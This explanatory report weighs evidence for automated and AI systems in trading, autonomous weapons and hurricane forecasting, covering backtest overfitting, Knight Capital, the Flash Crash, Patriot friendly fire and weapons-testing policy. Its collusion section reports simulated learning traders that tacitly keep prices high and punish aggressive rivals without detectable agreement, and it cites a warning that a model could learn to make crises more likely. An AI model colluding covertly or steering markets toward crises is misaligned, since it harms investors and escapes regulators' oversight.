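According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price or timing. Many algorithmic trading programs follow fixed rules and do not learn.

Machines trade much faster than people. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied message records from the London Stock Exchange and reported in 2022 that firms race to trade on the same information roughly once a minute in each large British stock. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, while a person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light. Machines are also well suited to execution, which means splitting a large order into small pieces so that it moves the price less. A firm can easily test execution by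 assigning orders at random to a person or a program and comparing the prices they get.

Market makers offer to both buy and sell, and earn the small gap between the two prices. Virtu, an American firm that does this by computer, disclosed before going public that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. No human trader is known to have a comparable record. But by the zero-failure rule, 1,238 days without a ruinous loss show only that such losses happen less than once in about 413 trading days, or 20 months.

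There is much less evidence for programs that choose investments to hold for months or years. The usual measure of their skill is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe asset's return, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, close to the long-run figure for American shares, it needs about 11 years of results to have an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the ratio is above zero. Firms rarely wait that long, so they test the strategy on past market data instead.

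### Why backtests mislead

A backtest is a trial of a trading strategy on past market data. A researcher can run thousands of them in an afternoon and keep the best, which may owe its result entirely to luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good it will look. If *N* independent strategies are all worthless and the researcher has *y* years of data, the best of them will have an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about

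[(1 − γ) *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))] / √*y*

where *Z*⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution and γ is about 0.577. The formula gives these values:

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Best Sharpe ratio, five years | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
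| 1 million | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The formula slightly overestimates the ratio for 1,000 strategies, where the exact figure is 3.24. Investors would normally consider a ratio that high outstanding.

Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a chance of under 1% that its true ratio was below zero. The best of 8,800 independent strategies would have reached about 1.9 by luck. The best rule here had a lower ratio because all the rules traded the same prices, so many were nearly identical.

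Researchers often hold back part of the data for a final test. This helps only if they use it once, because a researcher who tries 20 strategies on the held-back data has turned it into another backtest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) points out that experienced researchers already know how markets moved in the held-back years, and may design a strategy around that knowledge without meaning to.

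Choosing the strategy with the best backtest can even make future losses more likely. This happens when a strategy's cumulative profit tends to return to a long-run level, because profit that is unusually far above that level tends to fall.

### Correcting for luck

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both the number of attempts and the shape of the returns. It starts by calculating SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of the *N* attempts would be expected to reach by luck. It then compares the observed ratio, SR, with this benchmark:

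deflated Sharpe ratio = *Z*[(SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* SR + (*k* − 1) SR²/4)]

*T* is the number of returns, for example one per trading day, and both ratios are daily, not annual. The skewness, *s*, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis, *k*, is high when extreme days are frequent. The result is a confidence level between 0 and 1.

For example, a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years looks almost certain to be genuine if it was the only one tried. If it was the best of 1,000 independent attempts whose results vary only by luck, SR₀ (the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone) is 1.46 a year, and the deflated ratio is 0.89, below the usual threshold of 0.95. If the strategy also has occasional heavy losses (a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10), the deflated ratio falls to 0.85. Harvey (2013) describes a related method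 that reduces a reported Sharpe ratio according to how many tests preceded it.

The probability of backtest overfitting measures whether the process for selecting a strategy works. The researcher divides the history into, say, 16 blocks, picks eight of them, and finds the strategy variant that did best on those eight. The researcher then ranks that variant against the others on the remaining eight, and repeats this for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen variant ranks in the bottom half on the remaining blocks. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this probability exceeds 5%. In one of their examples it was 74%, and the chosen variant lost money in about 78% of the splits. For a real investment strategy, the probability of overfitting was at most 4%.

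Both methods depend on an honest count of how many strategies were tried, which outsiders rarely get. A low probability of overfitting shows only that the best strategy in the backtest tends to keep its rank among those tested, and it can still lose money if they are all bad. Neither method can account for a crash that is missing from the data. For example, skewness calculated from five calm years will be mild even if the strategy would lose heavily in a panic.

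### Why a market is hard to simulate

Testing a strategy on old prices relies on the assumption that its own trades would not have changed them. That assumption is reasonable for an order of 100 shares in a large company, but not for orders that make up a fifth of the day's volume. Engineers can build a simulated market that responds to orders, but they have to model the other traders, including how they behave when frightened.

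Those traders also adapt, and a backtest can't include tricks they invent in response to the program. A pattern in prices fades as more firms trade on it, and some opponents look for programs to exploit, as attackers did with KataGo. Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty in 2016, placed large orders that he intended to cancel, so that programs reading the list of waiting orders would misjudge demand.

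Crises are the hardest events to sample. Showing with 95% confidence that a strategy suffers a ruinous loss less than once a century would take 300 years of trading without such a loss. Running 100 copies of the strategy doesn't shorten that period, because the same crisis would hit them all on the same day.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, failed for reasons unrelated to a bad strategy. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it failed.

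Knight's router divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. It originally counted the shares bought and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and so kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold another $3.15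 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Its trades moved the market too. In 37 stocks the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

Several simple checks would have prevented the loss or cut it short. A second technician could have noticed the missing server, and a retest in 2005 could have found the broken counter. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these up as alerts. A program that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it would have detected the fault almost at once.

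Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated. At the average pace, the position passed that limit in under a second, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Staff watched the total grow on a screen that didn't display the limit. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

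The router carried at least 1% of American share trading, but its clean record could not have warned anyone about the Power Peg code, because the orders it had handled correctly for years had not run that code. A smaller accident in October 2011 was more informative. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks quoted prices based on leftover test data. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders.

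### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The programs at the centre of the Flash Crash mostly worked as designed, unlike Knight's program, which did something its owner never intended. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies trading records for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and quotes the official timeline.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this "hot potato" trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

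As a simplified example of such a loop, suppose the only contracts traded are those the program sells, and each changes hands *m* times within a minute. The program will then sell 0.09*m* contracts for each one it has just sold, so its selling accelerates if *m* is above about 11 and dies down if it is below.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The fast firms and other short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000, so they could trade the contracts among themselves but not absorb them. Unfilled buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.

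Individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, but orders went to other exchanges, where there were few buyers. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent more than two minutes after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but an investor whose shares had sold automatically at half price had to take the loss.

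In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME Group disputed the importance of the mutual fund's sale, saying it made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. This figure is more consistent with the official account than it seems, because when volume is rising fast, 9% of the previous minute's volume is a smaller share of the current minute's, and much of the remaining volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Still, the sale alone doesn't explain why buyers had become so scarce. US authorities later accused Sarao of contributing with his false orders that day.

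Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Testing each program separately could therefore have given normal results. A limit that stopped the selling program when the price fell too far would have broken the loop, even if nobody had foreseen it.

| Control | Knight Capital | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing orders sent with orders received | Would have caught it almost at once | No use, because the seller intended every order |
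| A limit on the firm's total position | Would have stopped it within seconds | Probably no use, because the fund had chosen the size of the sale |
| A price limit on the program's orders | Would have stopped only the trades in stocks that moved sharply | Would have interrupted the selling |
| A kill switch | Would have worked if staff had known when to use it | Would have helped only if the fund had seen the danger within 13 minutes |
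| A pause on every exchange at once | Would have helped in a minority of the stocks | Worked in futures, missing in shares |

### What the rules require

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on orders before they reach it. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, look mistaken in price or size, or seem to be duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The checks are like the runtime guard on a driverless car or drone, but their task is easier because a program can count orders and dollars exactly and doesn't have to recognise a pedestrian.

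But the rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when the firm's router malfunctioned. Knight's staff had listed their controls, confirmed that each one worked and concluded that the firm complied. They had not considered what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, gives more detail on testing. Firms must test an algorithm away from live markets and then introduce it with caps on its orders and positions. Each year they must stress-test their systems with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They also need a kill function that cancels all their waiting orders, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost less than $1 million. The volume test is weaker because it checks whether a system can handle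 the traffic of a crisis, not whether it makes sensible decisions in one.

A control that only warns a trader is also much weaker than one that blocks the order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, and an execution program sold $1.4 billion before he cancelled the rest. Share prices fell briefly across Europe, with the largest falls in the Nordic countries.

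Exchanges provide a last defence with circuit breakers. All American share trading pauses if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13%, and stops for the rest of the day at 20%. Since the Flash Crash, limits on single stocks have also applied across all exchanges at once, which closes the gap in protection that let Accenture's shares fall as they did. But pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of them made it harder to value funds that held the paused shares.

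### What regulators say about AI

The Nordic crash led European regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, included the results in a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, published in February. It found that supervisors had been applying the rules on pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing in different ways, and it added guidance on AI because more trading firms now use it.

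Central banks worry more about many systems acting together. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might all sell at once, and that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. These are warnings about what could happen, and there is no public count of runaway orders per million sent, comparable to crashes per million miles driven.

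### Programs that learn to collude

Experiments give some support to the worry about joint behaviour. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple learning programs competing on price in a simulated market learned to keep prices high. In most settings, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. No one had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times, so chance does not explain the result. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, in a market that never changed.

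Dou, Goldstein and Ji extended the idea to financial markets in a 2025 working paper. Their simulated traders had private information about an asset's value and learned to trade on it less aggressively, which kept their joint profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative. When there was little random trading in the market, they kept this up by punishing any rival that traded too aggressively. When there was a lot of random trading, each program stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, having wrongly learned that it was never profitable. A regulator looking for messages or an agreement would find neither, and a firm testing its program alone would miss the problem because it appears only when several learning programs trade together.

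Trading systems can crowd into the same positions without any strategy to do so. In August 2007, many hedge funds with similar computer models lost heavily within days, probably because one of them had to sell its holdings and pushed down the prices of everyone else's. Language models may be less prone to herding than people. In 2025, two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people, and found that the models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than people did. But thousands of copies of one model, given the same news, could still reach the same decision without copying anyone.

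### Language models with real money

The best-known live trial of language models as traders is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. For 17 days in October and November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency contracts. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek's V3.1 gained 5%. The four American models lost between 31% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 63% (GPT-5).

Live trading removes the main weakness of a backtest, since no model can have trained on data from the future. But a 17-day trial is far too short to measure skill. By the formula for backtests, the best of six traders with no skill would have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of about 6 over that period. The models also all traded the same few coins on the same days, so the trial covered only one period in one market. It can't rank the six models, all of which are now more than a year old.

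The losses are slightly more informative than the gains because they show that a capable general model could take risks large enough to lose more than half its money in under three weeks. The trial was still safe to run because each account held only $10,000, too little to move the market.

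## What evidence can be gathered on autonomous weapons?

An army can collect good evidence about parts of an autonomous weapon's task, such as whether a radar can tell an aircraft from a missile. But in peacetime it has no real enemy to test the weapon against, and it can't limit the harm from the weapon's mistakes as easily as a trading firm can limit its losses. Evidence about how often a weapon attacks the wrong target in war is much scarcer, and most public figures come from the companies and armies that make or use the weapons.

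### From ships' guns to hunting drones

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. FAS, an American research group, quoted this definition when it first appeared in 2012. Some weapons that fit this definition are decades old. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system, the Patriot air defence system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

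Governments have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people often confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" weapons. It is clearer to ask what a person still decides:

| Weapon | What it attacks | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
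| Drone with terminal guidance | One object that the pilot has marked | Which object to attack; software flies the last stretch |
| Patriot | Ballistic missiles and aircraft | Whether to approve each shot or allow automatic fire |
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships | Missiles and aircraft close to the ship | When to allow automatic fire, and when to stop it |
| Harpy | Enemy radars that are transmitting | Where and when to launch it |
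| Drone that finds its own vehicles or people | Whatever its software matches to a type of target | The area, the time and the type of target |

Any of these weapons can hit the wrong target or miss a real threat, and reducing one error often increases the other. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A weapon that fires more readily would do better in the first situation and worse in the second, so testers need to measure both error rates.

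A mistaken attack can also start or widen a war. In a war game that RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Nobody can measure how often mistaken attacks would do this, because it depends on how another government reacts.

### Why the record is so thin

To show that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need 3,000 engagements without such a mistake. The newest interceptors for the Patriot air defense system cost roughly $4 million each, so firing one each time would cost about $12 billion. Testers can check identification far more cheaply by flying friendly aircraft past the radar and recording what the system would have done. But this doesn't test how the system responds to an enemy who is trying to fool it.

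Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes an attempt to fool a robot's detection software in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training the software to detect marines who walked around the robot. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software had learned what a walking person looks like, so it would have scored extremely well on a test with more walking marines.

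Good evidence can also go out of date within weeks when an enemy adapts. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Excalibur doesn't use AI to choose targets, but an AI-guided drone that depends on a radio link or a camera has similar weaknesses.

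After a strike, the attacker may not know what it hit. On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, believing they were stopping a bomber. The military defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. The missile hit the car the crew aimed at, so the attack would have counted as a success in a log of hits and misses.

The same problem affects the human benchmark. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for the *New York Times Magazine* in 2017. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the American-led coalition acknowledged. An autonomous weapon that killed civilians in one strike in 50 would look far better than human crews by the journalists' count and far worse by the coalition's.

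Armies also have a good reason to keep test results secret, because an enemy could exploit any weakness the results revealed. Outsiders therefore cannot check a claim that a weapon is reliable.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is unusually well documented, although the Pentagon kept the full report secret. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its computers classify each one and display it as an icon. The system also sends coded signals to aircraft, and a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code.

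The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot units. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas the units were defending, and the units fired at all nine. The panel judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British military's inquiry found that its classification criteria were too broad and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no good way to check with others, and they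 had about a minute to decide.

On 2 April the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander who saw the false track ordered the launchers brought to "ready" but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Earlier tests had revealed the problem with the identification codes. The Defense Science Board wrote that the codes had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix them. As with Knight Capital's 97 e-mails about Power Peg, the evidence existed but didn't lead to a repair.

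The panel also found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to this war. Engineers had designed the system to act largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained crews to trust it. In Iraq, there were about 41,000 allied flights and only nine enemy missiles to engage. Patriots mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft on two of those flights, or one in 20,500, but those aircraft made up two of the 11 targets engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles during the same number of flights, the same error rate would have made about two of 902 targets friendly. The danger of automatic fire therefore depended heavily on how many friendly aircraft were flying for each enemy missile.

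These numbers are too small to give a precise failure rate. With two mistakes, the 95% upper bound is about one in 6,500 flights, which assumes the flights were independent. Many flights never came near a battery, and others passed several. The nine missile engagements are even weaker evidence, because the true miss rate could still be as high as 28% if all nine succeeded.

Experts disagree about which part of the system to blame. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, blamed a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces them, along with the *Vincennes* disaster, to how the military buys systems and develops software. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriot couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, it needed much stricter rules for firing. American and British aircraft controlled the sky, so almost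 any aircraft in it was friendly.

The Defense Science Board recommended better identification, safe routes for returning aircraft and more operator control. Operator control would be harder to maintain in a heavy missile attack, when crews have little time to consider each shot.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the American rules. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has no clear definition. It doesn't mean that a person must approve every attack. Michael Horowitz, who was the Pentagon official in charge of the directive's 2023 update, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials often claim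 it does.

The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. It must also be robust enough to minimise the chance and consequences of an unintended attack. If engineers change the software, or the system changes through learning, testers must check it again.

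Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Several types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks on the scale Patriot was built for. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone whose pilot marks the target, are also exempt.

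These requirements are sensible, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests, so two review panels could reach opposite decisions from the same 50 successful trials. By the zero-failure rule, those trials rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon should cover the whole chain of software that finds, selects and attacks a target. Otherwise, a reliable missile can pass its tests and then receive the wrong target from another program.

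The January 2023 version is the latest the Pentagon is known to have published. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command.

Congress may put some of the rules into law. Liang reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could eventually give the military a count of failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of uses. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the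 Pentagon.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop work that the law did not require. He expected to save $300 million a year and said a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. By January 2026 they had risen to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173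 in 2025.

GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Staff told the auditors that they now oversaw weapons outside their expertise and that there were gaps in fields such as electronic warfare. They also said that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. Expertise in electronic warfare matters especially for drones, because jamming is one of the main defences against them.

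The cuts also reduced the office's influence. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that the office had lost senior civilians whose rank put them on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Testers need enough authority to make someone act on their findings, as Patriot's unrepaired identification system shows.

Oversight is thinnest for weapons on the Pentagon's fast track. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive, stating that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations. GAO's evidence concerns staff and workload, so it doesn't show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

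The Pentagon wants to field autonomous weapons much faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and it should begin work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The main deadlines Vincent lists concern leadership, careers in robotics and powers to buy equipment. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a Senate bill proposes a similar command whose head would also be the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems. This could speed up testing, but the person responsible for using the weapons would also judge whether they were ready.

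### Drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

The war in Ukraine has produced far more drone attacks than any test programme could. Ukraine's government counted about 820,000 drone hits in 2025 that units had confirmed with video. This is an army's own count, and units with confirmed hits earn points they can exchange for equipment. People piloted most of these drones. The count also leaves out drones that missed, so it can't give a success rate.

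Independent researchers have provided a rough baseline. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot and the part of the front. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team in Ukraine, wrote that 43% of his team's flights hit the intended target, or 20% to 30% if aborted missions counted as failures. His figures come from one team, but they show how much the definition of failure can change the result.

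Jamming often breaks a drone pilot's radio link just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target from a distance and software steers the drone the rest of the way. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, has advertised severalfold increases in hit rates. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS is independent of the makers, but Bondar relied on people in Ukraine's forces and drone industry, and didn't publish a count of flights that others could check.

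An increase that large is probably at least partly real, because the software addresses a known cause of failure. But pilots may choose clearer targets or better weather for guided drones, which would exaggerate the benefit. A fair trial would assign guided and unguided drones to similar missions at random and count every launch.

Users have also contradicted makers' claims. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using the Altius in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. The Altius is a loitering munition made by the American company Anduril, which replied that it expects failures as it develops weapons.

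These hit rates don't measure how often software chooses the wrong target, because a person usually chose the target. Evidence about weapons that choose their own targets is mostly anecdotal. Saker, a Ukrainian company, told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out attacks without human control on a small scale, but gave no error rate. A panel of UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which its operators could program to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone that way.

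One published error rate is for Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people as suspected militants but fires no weapon. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the army had accepted Lavender after a check found about 90% of its choices correct. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza. If the same rate held for all of them, up to about 3,700 were not militants. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army denied using a system that identifies militants, calling Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

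### Could any test be enough?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A machine feels no fear or anger, and it doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could hold fire until it had clearly identified its target. These advantages are plausible, but they depend on software that can recognise civilians and on an army willing to lose some machines because they held fire.

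Opponents such as Human Rights Watch doubt that a machine could reliably tell civilians from fighters, especially when fighters wear no uniform. Someone carrying a rifle may be a combatant, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Testers would have to reproduce these situations and also simulate an enemy who exploits what the software has learned. Many opponents also object to letting a machine decide to kill, however accurate it is, and no test result could resolve that objection.

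Human error rates may be high, in which case it would take fewer attacks to show that an autonomous weapon does better. Suppose human crews kill civilians in 10% of attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in 5%. By the formula RAND used for cars, about 124 attacks would give an 80% chance of showing the improvement. Ukraine's drone units carry out that many attacks in a few hours. It would be harder to find out who died in each attack, establish the human rate for similar attacks, and finish before the enemy changed tactics.

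Testing provides the strongest evidence when a weapon's task is narrow. Incoming missiles at sea move unlike almost anything else, and a ship's crew can watch the surrounding water. Nothing comparable limits what a drone encounters when it searches a town for fighters. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a similar distinction. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict, and for limits on where, for how long and against what the rest can be used. Governments have discussed such rules at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks.

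The same question caused a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical for defence, but that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He supported partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

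*Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) reports that before Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on social media that the military had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also wrote that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. But the contract terms he wanted would have permitted any lawful use, and Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its review. After the statement, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military himself and of endangering the country.

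Amodei's statement is an informed judgement from a company that risked losing business over it, but it included no failure rates. It was also about general models like Claude, so it is little evidence about a small program that only recognises tanks. Neither Parnell nor Michael cited test results for either kind of system in the remarks that Toropin and O'Brien reported.

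## What made good evidence possible in weather forecasting and cancer screening?

Researchers in weather forecasting and breast screening can check AI predictions against what happened. Forecasters learn within days where a hurricane went, and doctors discover many of the tumours that a screening missed within about two years. Such tests would be impractical for weapons, because an army may never learn whom its weapon hit.

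### Checking every hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and top wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare every forecast with the "best track", a careful reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. They score computer models the same way, and compare methods only on forecasts that all of them made. To measure how difficult the season was to forecast, they also score a simple formula based on the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms.

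*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts from the 2025 season, the first in which the centre used AI models in live forecasting. Position errors are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

| Average error in 2025 | Google DeepMind's model | Official forecast | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position after 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 293.5 |
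| Atlantic, position after 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 428.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, position after 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 230.9 |
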